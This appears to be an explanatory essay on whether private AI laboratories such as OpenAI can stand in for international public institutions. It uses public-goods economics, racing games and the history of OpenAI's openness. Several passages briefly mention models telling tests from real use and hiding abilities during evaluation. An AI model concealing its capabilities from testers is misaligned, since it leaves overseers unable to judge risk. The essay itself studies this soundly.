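# Can private AI laboratories take the place of international public institutions?

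## What would laboratories have to supply to replace public institutions?

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also publish research, give away software tools, fund safety work and promise to hold back models they judge too dangerous. In aviation and nuclear power, where an accident in one country can harm others, comparable work is done by international public institutions that governments create and are accountable for, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some people think the companies' voluntary efforts can do the same job for AI. Others think only legally binding rules can limit what the companies build.

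### Laboratories, weights, compute and tests

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, while some governments go by the number of calculations used in training. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the competing definitions, including the view that "frontier AI" is mere hype, and finds no agreed one. The choice of definition affects which models a rule covers. A capability definition moves with the technology, so last year's leading model drops out of scope without having changed, whereas a fixed number of calculations stays the same until someone amends it.

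Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce the weights, and it requires many specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

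A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including abilities its developer does not want it to have, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Someone competent therefore needs to interpret published test scores.

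### Goods, norms, promises and limits

Economists use "public good" in a narrow sense that goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1954 work. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and it is impractical to stop anyone from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a study for the United Nations University, that both properties come in degrees. In AI, an open-source tool for testing models is a good example of a public good because a university, a regulator and a rival company can all run it once the code is online.

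With a members-only good, or "club good," one person's use also does not leave less for others, but the members decide who can use it. For example, if several laboratories confidentially share reports about attacks on their models, each report can help every member, but a small developer or a government outside the group sees none of them.

A free chatbot is not a public good, because the company can close any account and every answer takes up chip time that another user might want. Released weights come much closer, since copying them costs almost nothing and the developer no longer controls who holds them. But a free copy is of little use to a hospital with no computing power or engineers. Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, makes this point in his foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, where he distinguishes the terms of a system, which an open licence describes, from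 who benefits from it, which is what "public good" describes. A UN-backed alliance certifies open software and data as "digital public goods" if they meet nine criteria. Marwala writes that no AI system has yet won formal recognition, although the body of the study mentions a very few tentative approvals.

A research norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, withhold, test or disclose, enforced only through reputation. For example, AI safety researchers have customarily posted their papers free online (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2025). A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. Examples include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit and most safety frameworks, the documents in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for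 and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

A binding limit is a restriction on developing or releasing AI that a public authority can enforce against a developer that has not consented to it. An example would be a statute that barred the release of any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute until a regulator had reviewed the test results. Voluntary practices can also become binding over time. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access and disclosure as "soft law", which shapes what formal oversight can later require, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few legal regimes have begun to make some voluntary practices mandatory.

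### Four kinds of openness

OpenAI's founders put openness into the company's name in 2015, and the word has covered at least four different things since.

A company can publish a model's design, its training procedure and the experiments that failed, while keeping the finished model to itself. Other researchers can then check the work and build on it, if they can afford the compute.

A laboratory can release a model's weights, which gives outsiders the model itself to study and adapt, though often without the training data or code that produced it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such releases, puts them at the centre of the openness debate for this reason. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it.

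A laboratory can disclose risks and test results while keeping its weights and methods secret. It may, for example, announce that its new model came close to a dangerous threshold in biology and describe the safeguards it added. Readers still depend on the company's account. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information seldom includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

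The last kind is giving outside examiners access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But most such access rests on private contracts, and the developer can influence when the examination happens, what it covers and what the examiners may publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for these audits and concede that the top two are not yet feasible. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

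A company can do any one of these and refuse the rest. One laboratory may keep its weights private but give government testers access months before a launch, while another releases its weights but keeps its own test results secret, so it makes little sense to rank them on a single scale. Being fully open in every way would be unsafe, since a detailed account of how a model might assist a chemical attack could itself assist one. This is the main argument for examiners with confidential access, who can verify claims that a company has good reason not to publish. Released weights are no substitute for these examiners, because outsiders can use them to test only that one model and can't learn from them about the next model or how the company decides what is safe enough.

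### What international institutions would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful list of tasks. It identifies eight and divides them among four model institutions, each with precedents in other fields. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so interest in public institutions came partly from inside the laboratories.

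| Proposed institution | Functions | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research base; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards; help countries apply them; monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips | International Civil Aviation Organization; IAEA; Financial Action Task Force | Slow procedures; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
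| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier systems; spread access to them | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities; lack of infrastructure and training among users |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct joint safety research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion project | Access to companies' models; drawing talent away from laboratories |

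Ho and colleagues offer these as idealised types, leave room for companies as participants, and do not claim their grouping is the best. The real arrangement may be much messier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises the possibility of a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies. Still, the list helps identify what a private substitute would have to deliver for each task.

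**Scientific consensus.** Laboratories hold much of the relevant evidence, and a panel they sponsored could in principle see unreleased models and internal test results that no public panel sees. The difficulty would be getting people to trust its findings. Ho and colleagues want experts to be insulated from politicians whose interests the findings affect. If companies sponsored the panel, its experts would have to be insulated from the people who sell the models. The laboratories would need to give their data to scientists they did not choose, accept a text they could not edit, and keep doing so after a report that hurt sales. They would also need participation as broad as that of the climate panel, whose assessment had 234 authors from 66 states. Public bodies have since started this work, including a United Nations scientific panel. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*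 (2026) already cites that panel's preliminary report of July 2026.

**Standards and checks.** Companies can write standards, perhaps faster than diplomats can. Ho and colleagues expect that an international organisation would need help from quicker expert bodies. Checking compliance is harder, and existing systems vary in how strictly they do it. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether a country has adopted good regulations and sometimes whether it enforces them. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. An industry association could use any of these methods on its own members, including inspections, if the members agreed.

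A private substitute would lack power over developers that never joined. Aviation standards are effective because states can close their airspace to flights from places without certification, and a private scheme would need a similarly strong penalty. Perhaps cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to anyone who failed an audit, but each company would have to turn away paying customers, and developers could evade the scheme if a single large provider declined to take part.

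**Access.** Ho and colleagues give three reasons why private supply may fall short. Commercial models may not suit every language or society, their prices may be too high for poorer users, and companies may restrict deep access to stop rivals from imitating the model. A laboratory could address all three by covering neglected languages better, varying prices with income, and giving trusted local developers fuller technical access. But many of the intended users would still lack infrastructure and training, which is the larger obstacle. Stinckwich and colleagues report that respondents from countries less ready for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local adaptation and training, though their survey had only 37 participants. A public AI collaborative could still involve companies by negotiating bulk contracts with laboratories, as Gavi does with drug manufacturers for vaccination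 programmes in low-income countries.

The case for private laboratories looks strongest in joint safety research. Frontier laboratories have the models, the chips and many of the specialists, and Ho and colleagues accept that safety research may go best close to where people build the systems. Money is not obviously lacking either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a $25 billion pledge by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, compared with up to £4 million in seed grants from Britain's AI Security Institute for projects to safeguard societal systems. The two figures cover different things, and the larger one is a pledge rather than spending.

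A substitute for the proposed project would also need rivals to share what they learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that they can, because some safety advances give little competitive advantage. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. The main reason for doubt, which Blomquist and colleagues raise, is that work that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, so a company has a strong reason to keep that work to itself. Even so, a laboratory could contribute a good deal without exposing its most valuable property, which partly solves the problem. Outsiders can develop many tests through an ordinary remote connection to a model. Research into a model's internal workings requires weights, but Ho and colleagues note that it doesn't always require the newest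 ones.

### Supplying and limiting

The original paper divides the eight functions into two groups, one covering research and diffusion and the other covering rulemaking and enforcement. Whether laboratories can replace public institutions depends on a similar distinction, between supplying things that everyone can use and imposing limits on developers who do not want them.

Shared resources can grow even when most laboratories contribute nothing, but a limit on dangerous models can fail if one laboratory refuses it. If one of five laboratories releases a good testing tool, the world has that tool even if the other four do nothing. But suppose four promise not to release models that can design a pathogen, and the fifth releases one. There are fewer such models than there would have been, but the public still faces the danger, and the four have lost sales to the fifth. Brundage and colleagues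 see the same problem in voluntary audits, where partial participation can penalise the careful companies and leave the public exposed to the least careful.

Private laboratories can supply some public goods on their own, but not others. Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a global public good, since nobody can be excluded from the benefit of a catastrophe that did not happen. Part of that benefit comes from knowledge, which a willing company can produce alone. Another part comes from restraint, where the outcome depends on what unwilling parties do. Some tasks involve both. Any competent group can write a safety standard, and its text is a public good, but writing it does not make a hostile competitor comply.

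Later proposals have concentrated on the second job. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint public-private project to train frontier models. Public institutions can also fail at this job, because states can refuse to join a treaty or cheat on it, and efforts to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention failed. But giving away many useful tools shows only that a laboratory can supply them, and it would take separate evidence to show that the laboratory could stop a competitor that had decided to go ahead.

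## When does a company gain by sharing, and when by breaking a limit?

A company that releases a safety tool for anyone to use pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, though it may still gain overall. If a company keeps a promise to hold back a powerful model, it can lose sales to rivals that broke the same promise or never made it. Economists analyzed both situations long before AI laboratories existed, mostly with governments, farmers and trade unions in mind, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI companies.

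### Who pays for a tool that everyone can use?

Samuelson's 1954 paper is about how much of a public good a society should buy. He described it as a mathematical version of a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had developed over the previous 75 years. A loaf of bread feeds one buyer, so it is worth what that buyer would pay. Every user of a public good enjoys the same unit, so its worth is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Even when that sum shows that a good is worth having, somebody still has to pay for it.

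In an invented example, five firms could all use a tool that detects when a model is hiding an ability during a test. The tool costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each firm, or 20 in total, so it is worth building. But a firm that built it alone would spend 10 to gain 4, so none does. If one of the five runs so many models that the tool is worth 12 to it, that firm builds the tool for a net gain of 2, and the other four each gain 4 for free.

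The economist Mancur Olson gave the general rule in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a group can be expected to supply a shared good alone if its share of the group's total gain is larger than the cost as a share of that gain. In the first case, each firm's share is 20% and the cost is 50% of the gain, so no firm would be expected to supply the tool alone. In the second, the large firm's share is 12 out of 28, or 43%, and the cost is 36%, so it would be expected to supply the tool.

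Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He called a group "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and he expected it to supply nothing without coercion or some separate reward. The five equal firms fall between these extremes. Three of them could split the cost at 3.33 each and gain 0.67 apiece, but two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4 to each of them. Every firm would rather be one of the two that stay out, since those gain the full 4. A firm will pay only if it thinks the deal would collapse without it, and Olson considered the outcome in such groups indeterminate.

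Frontier laboratories are few and unequal in size, which on this account are about the best conditions for acting as a group. Olson's evidence that small groups act more readily is suggestive at best. He cited a study of a large bank in which committees that took action averaged 6.5 members and the rest averaged 14. Those committee members all worked for one employer, so the finding may not apply to laboratories, which compete for the same customers.

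Even a privileged group usually ends up with too little of the good. Suppose an improvement to the tool costs 5 and is worth 3 to the large firm and 1 to each of the others. Its total value is 7, which is more than it costs, but the large firm would lose 2 by paying for it and so leaves the tool as it is. A firm that shares in this way will tend to pay only for what it needs itself. The arrangement also puts most of the burden on the largest member, a pattern that Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought it could explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of NATO's costs.

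His remedy was the "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that each member receives depending on whether they contributed. A members-only good can be such a reward. The five firms could publish the tool for everyone but exchange confidential reports of attacks only among those that helped pay for the tool. A firm that values the reports at more than its share of the cost will then join, even though it could have used the tool for free. This works only while the reports stay confidential.

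### Which goods need everyone?

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by how much cooperation they need. He gave separate chapters to goods that one state can supply, goods that depend on the states that contribute least, goods that depend on everyone's combined effort, and mutual restraint, which he described as "agreeing what states ought not to do". The table adds AI examples.

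| Class | What success depends on | Example outside AI | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable and willing supplier | Deflecting an asteroid | An open-source tool for testing models |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all contributions | Slowing climate change | Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them |
| Weakest link | The party that does least | Eradicating polio | Keeping thieves away from several companies' equally dangerous model weights |
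| Mutual restraint | Each party refraining from something it could do | A ban on nuclear tests | Withholding models that could help design a pathogen |

Most of the tools that laboratories already give away belong in the first row. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that even these goods tend to be undersupplied, because each state able to provide them would rather another state paid.

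One failure can ruin either a weakest-link good or an agreement on mutual restraint, but the two need different remedies. A laboratory with poor security still wants to protect its weights, but it may lack money or skilled staff. Its richer rivals have a selfish reason to help, just as rich countries have a reason to pay for polio vaccination in poor ones. A laboratory that releases a model the others have agreed to withhold usually does so for profit. Free tools and training do little to prevent that, so the others have to make the breach less profitable.

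Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) also has a chapter on coordination and global standards, and the Carnegie Council's summary of the book mentions international timekeeping as one of his examples. A common format for reporting AI accidents would be similar. Once most laboratories use it, a company that invents its own format mainly inconveniences itself, so the standard needs little enforcement and private bodies can maintain it.

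Two environmental treaties show how an agreement's design affects restraint. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Barrett attributed much of the difference in results to these rules. Anomaly finds this incomplete, because industry had cheap substitutes for the chemicals that damage ozone but not for fossil fuels. A laboratory that withholds its best model also has no cheap way to replace the lost revenue, so a penalty strong enough for the ozone treaty may be too weak for AI.

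Anomaly also doubts that every restraint counts as a public good. EPAR (2016), a policy research group at the University of Washington, quotes Barrett's definition in a survey of such definitions. Part of that definition is that successfully supplying the good makes people everywhere better off. Barrett counted a ban on therapeutic cloning as such a good. Anomaly objects that it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about the ban, and that the idea of a public good is useful because it picks out benefits everyone can recognise, whatever their moral views. This objection applies to some AI limits but not others. Nearly everyone gains if no model helps a terrorist start a pandemic. A general slowdown in AI progress is more contestable, because a patient hoping for a new drug might reasonably count it as a loss.

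### Why is a promise to wait tempting to break?

In a second invented example, two firms have each promised to delay a powerful model until safety work catches up. The 2026 proposals for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains, would have laboratories make such promises. Each firm can wait as promised or race. The numbers are the firms' own payoffs, including any harm they would suffer from an accident.

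| | Firm B waits | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Suppose the firms choose once, at the same time, whether to race or wait. If B waits, A gets 8 by racing and 5 by waiting. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by waiting. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0. Each would have got 5 if both had kept their promises to wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) wrote that in its single-round form, decentralisation is "fatal to the collective good".

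A fine on racing can reverse the result if it is above 3. With a fine of 4, a firm gets 4 from racing and 5 from waiting if the other firm waits, and −4 from racing and −2 from waiting if the other firm races, so waiting is now better in both cases. With a fine of 2.5, each firm wants to race only if the other waits, because racing alone still yields more than waiting (5.5 against 5) but racing against a racer yields less.

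These figures assume that the authority catches every breach. If it catches half, the fine has to exceed 6. A fine larger than a company can pay has no more effect than one that takes everything the company owns, which matters if an accident could cost more than any company is worth.

The two firms could try to penalise each other privately. Each might deposit 4 with a third party, who would pay it to charity if the depositor raced. But somebody has to decide what counts as racing, and if the firm that loses its deposit disputes the decision, a court has to enforce the contract. Even this private arrangement therefore relies on public authority.

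A firm outside the agreement is harder to deal with. Olson noticed that when firms restrict output together to keep prices high, they usually need every firm in the market to join. A firm that stays out can expand and take the customers the others have given up, so each firm can hold out for better terms before joining. He allowed an exception when the outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands, because it then can't take the whole gain and the agreement may survive. A laboratory short of chips might be in that position, unable to serve all the customers its waiting rivals had turned away. But even if the rivals kept much of their revenue, the public would be less well protected, since an outsider with a small market share can still release a dangerous model.

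### When can repetition hold an agreement together?

Laboratories face the same rivals repeatedly, so a firm that breaks a promise today can lose the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose the two firms play the same game every round, with no known last round, and each promises to wait unless the other races, after which it will race forever. The threat to race forever is credible in one respect, because a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

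Let w be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. At w = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round counts as 9 today, and the same payoff one round later counts as 8.1. Waiting forever is worth 5 + 5w + 5w² + … = 5/(1 − w). If the rival sees a breach after one round, cheating brings 8 once and nothing afterwards. Waiting is at least as good as cheating when 5/(1 − w) is at least 8, that is, when w is at least 3/8.

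A patient company can easily meet that condition, since a weight of 3/8 means caring less than half as much about the next round as about this one. But w also depends on the chance that there will be a next round worth playing. If a firm has a patience of 0.9 but believes there is only a 40% chance that the competition will still be open after the present race, its effective weight is 0.36 and the agreement fails. The problem would be worse if both firms knew which round was the last. Neither could punish a breach in that round, so both would race. They would then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they would race in that one too, and so on back to the first round.

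Slow detection also weakens the agreement. A company can train a model inside its own data centres for months before a rival has any proof. If a company that cheats collects 8 a round for k rounds before the other notices, the agreement holds only if wᵏ is at least 3/8. At a weight of 0.9, waiting for ever is worth 50, while cheating is worth 49.0 over nine rounds and 52.1 over ten. The agreement therefore survives a detection delay of nine rounds but not ten. An independent evaluator who could detect a breach sooner would help to sustain the agreement, even without any power to punish.

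Suppose that a third company, which is not part of the agreement, makes enough progress to cut the reward for joint waiting from 5 to 1, while the other payoffs stay the same. Waiting for ever is then worth only 1/(1 − w), and the required weight rises from 3/8 to 7/8. Firms with a weight of 0.9 still barely meet it, but they can no longer tolerate slow detection, because two unnoticed rounds of cheating are worth 15.2 and waiting is worth 10. An outsider's progress can therefore make the agreement fail even if the two firms trust each other as much as before.

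Meeting these conditions makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to race every round, racing every round is also stable, so the firms need some reason to expect cooperation. A threat of permanent punishment may not be believed, because both firms would gain by starting to wait again after a breach, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. But without forgiveness, a single misunderstanding could end the agreement for good.

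When more than two firms have agreed to a limit, punishing a violator by racing also hurts the firms that kept their word. Those firms could instead penalize only the violator, for instance by excluding it from a confidential exchange of threat reports. This would deter a firm only if it lost more by missing the reports than it gained by racing.

### How do rivals, information and trust change the race?

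The invented game offers two choices, while real companies can cut safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such cuts. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster whoever caused it, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

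A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues found that the point where no team gains by changing its level of safety depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at full enmity (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

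The next table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas yield when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These figures come from a simple model and are not forecasts. Comparing rows is more useful than reading any single figure. Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column, and halving the enmity lowers the danger or leaves it at zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

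In this model, ignorance of capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge of them, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Public knowledge can be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. Laboratories now publish test scores when they release models, which puts them nearer to the public case than to ignorance.

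Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were more hopeful about openness in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe a game with the same form as the invented one above. A firm that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p should cooperate when its expected payoff from doing so is higher than its expected payoff from defecting.

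In the invented game, no value of p is high enough to make waiting the better choice, because racing has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to wait. This is true of any single-round prisoner's dilemma. But if lawsuits and lost customers cut the reward for racing alone from 8 to 4, a firm's best reply is to do what its rival does. It should then wait if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait.

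Askell and colleagues name four factors besides trust that each lower this threshold. In the example, it falls to one half if the reward for joint waiting rises from 5 to 6 (more shared upside), the loss from waiting alone falls from 2 to 1 (low exposure), the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 (low advantage), or each firm loses 1 when both race (shared downside). The four effects are equal only because of the numbers chosen. Each change also makes the rival more likely to wait, so better incentives and greater trust can reinforce each other.

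Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies bear much of the cost of a failure. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, many of the people it might harm are not customers, and a company facing strict rules in one country can move to another.

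Their proposals include joint research, which can reduce the cost of acting safely, and more openness to outside scrutiny. They suggest that firms open up in steps, each disclosing more as the others do, so that none has much to gain by backing out at any stage.

The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Armstrong and colleagues worry about firms learning how capable their rivals are, while Askell and colleagues want firms to learn whether their rivals are behaving responsibly. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder trust. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a test report showing that a model is safe may also reveal how far ahead it is. A confidential evaluator could confirm that a laboratory had completed its safety tests without giving competitors the scores.

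### What do these models leave out?

All of these games depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. If being first is worth little, the temptation to race may disappear. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases. They also note that a race may have no end point, in which case laboratories would keep competing to stay ahead and have more chances to reward or punish each other.

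Real cooperation also comes in degrees. A company can complete all but one of its promised tests and believe that it has kept its word. Another may cut safety spending without realising how dangerous this is. Askell and colleagues list both problems among the limits of their analysis, along with the assumption that each firm understands exactly what the other has done. If a promise is vague, a rival may not know whether it has been broken, which makes a threat to retaliate much less effective.

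The models treat each company as a single decision-maker with a fixed goal. But employees can object to a release, investors can press for one, and a new chief executive can abandon a predecessor's promises. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their paper that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. A laboratory whose staff would refuse to work on a reckless project has a lower payoff from racing than the tables show.

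Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner and the same enmity between every pair of teams. The teams in their model cut safety even though they suffer fully from any disaster. Real companies bear only part of the harm they might do to others, so the model may understate the danger in this respect.

Neither paper's game includes a payoff for the public. This matters most when the firms cooperate, because an agreement that is good for both can be bad for everyone else. A price war is also a prisoner's dilemma, and customers benefit when the firms fail to cooperate. Two laboratories that agree to delay their models might be preventing an accident or protecting sales of their existing products, and the payoffs would be 5 each in both cases.

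## What became of OpenAI's promise to be open?

OpenAI's founders created it as a non-profit in December 2015 to supply AI research as a public good. Technology companies already published much of their research, but commercial interests still guided it, according to Fortune (2015). Eleven years later, OpenAI sells access to its leading models, keeps their design secret and is reportedly preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

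### From sharing research to sharing a product

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) hoped to become a research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI's 2018 Charter was more guarded about publishing. Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, set out a new list of aims in *Our principles*. The table compares OpenAI's commitments in each text.

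| | Announcement, 2015 | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code | Publish most research for now; later publish less, but share more work on safety, policy and standards | Nothing on publishing |
| Patents | Share any patents with the world | Nothing | Nothing |
| Other laboratories | Collaborate freely with many institutions | Stop competing with a careful project close to success, and help it | Work with governments, international agencies and other projects when serious safety problems need solving |
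| Money | Stay free from financial obligations | Raise substantial resources while minimising conflicts of interest | Buy huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small |
| Public benefit | Build value for everyone rather than shareholders | Use any influence over advanced AI for the benefit of all | Put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible |

Between 2015 and 2026, the main focus of OpenAI's aims shifted from published research, which is a public good, to access to products, which is not.

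In its Charter, OpenAI still promised "public goods" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But it expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns". It did not explain which concerns would count or who would judge them, and it gave no commercial reason for publishing less.

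OpenAI's Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The pledge would matter most near the end of a race, when agreements between rivals are hardest to sustain. Its weakness is that OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough to deserve help, and would settle the terms case by case.

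Altman's 2026 list of principles does not repeat the pledge to step aside for a safer project. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, although *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that it had. The Charter, which contains the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and in September a commentator's newsletter, Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, treated its wording as current. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, OpenAI also agreed with state officials in 2025 that its new company would adopt the Charter as the principles for pursuing its mission. Yet in its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five newer principles as its guide, so the company has two sets of principles, only one of which contains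 the pledge.

In *Our principles*, Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. He does not mention the missing pledge or explain its omission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the pledge still holds and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

OpenAI has made smaller changes with less notice. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding announcement on the day it appeared, including OpenAI's wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the version now on OpenAI's website, the phrase ends "as possible", without "safely". American charities must also state their mission in annual tax filings, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces OpenAI's revisions. The earliest filings included a wish to share plans and capabilities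 openly, which OpenAI removed in 2018. The programmer and blogger Willison found that OpenAI added "safely" in 2022 and cut almost the whole text in 2024, leaving one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

That cut also removed the claim to be "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors. A commentary from The Fletcher School at Tufts University interprets the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, though it acknowledges that the company still discusses safety in other descriptions of its mission. A shorter mission statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI does compared with its record of what it released and withheld.

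### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but OpenAI released only a small version with 124 million and kept back the training data and code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam.

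OpenAI then released a larger version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It used the nine months to study the risks with outside partners, and reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). People asked by Cornell University researchers to rate the credibility of the model's text gave the full version 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the 774-million version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

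The delay could also protect people only until someone else built a similar model. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University released their own full-size copy, which they estimated cost about $50,000 to train. After that, OpenAI's restraint no longer protected anyone from a model of that size, although it may still have encouraged other laboratories to consider misuse before releasing models.

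Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2's weights "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He is judging with hindsight, since OpenAI did not know in February 2019 how people would use the model and had to wait only nine months to find out. The episode shows that a laboratory can overestimate a danger, and that releasing a model in stages lets it correct the mistake. But anyone could download the model released at each stage of GPT-2, whereas in most of its later releases OpenAI kept the weights and gave the public access to a service.

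### From GPT-3 to open weights again

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the control of the non-profit. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI released its next language model, GPT-3, in 2020. The company published a paper that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the sources of its training data. It did not release the weights, and instead sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model remotely. OpenAI said it did this because the income would pay for its research, because few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and because it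 could cut off customers who misused the model.

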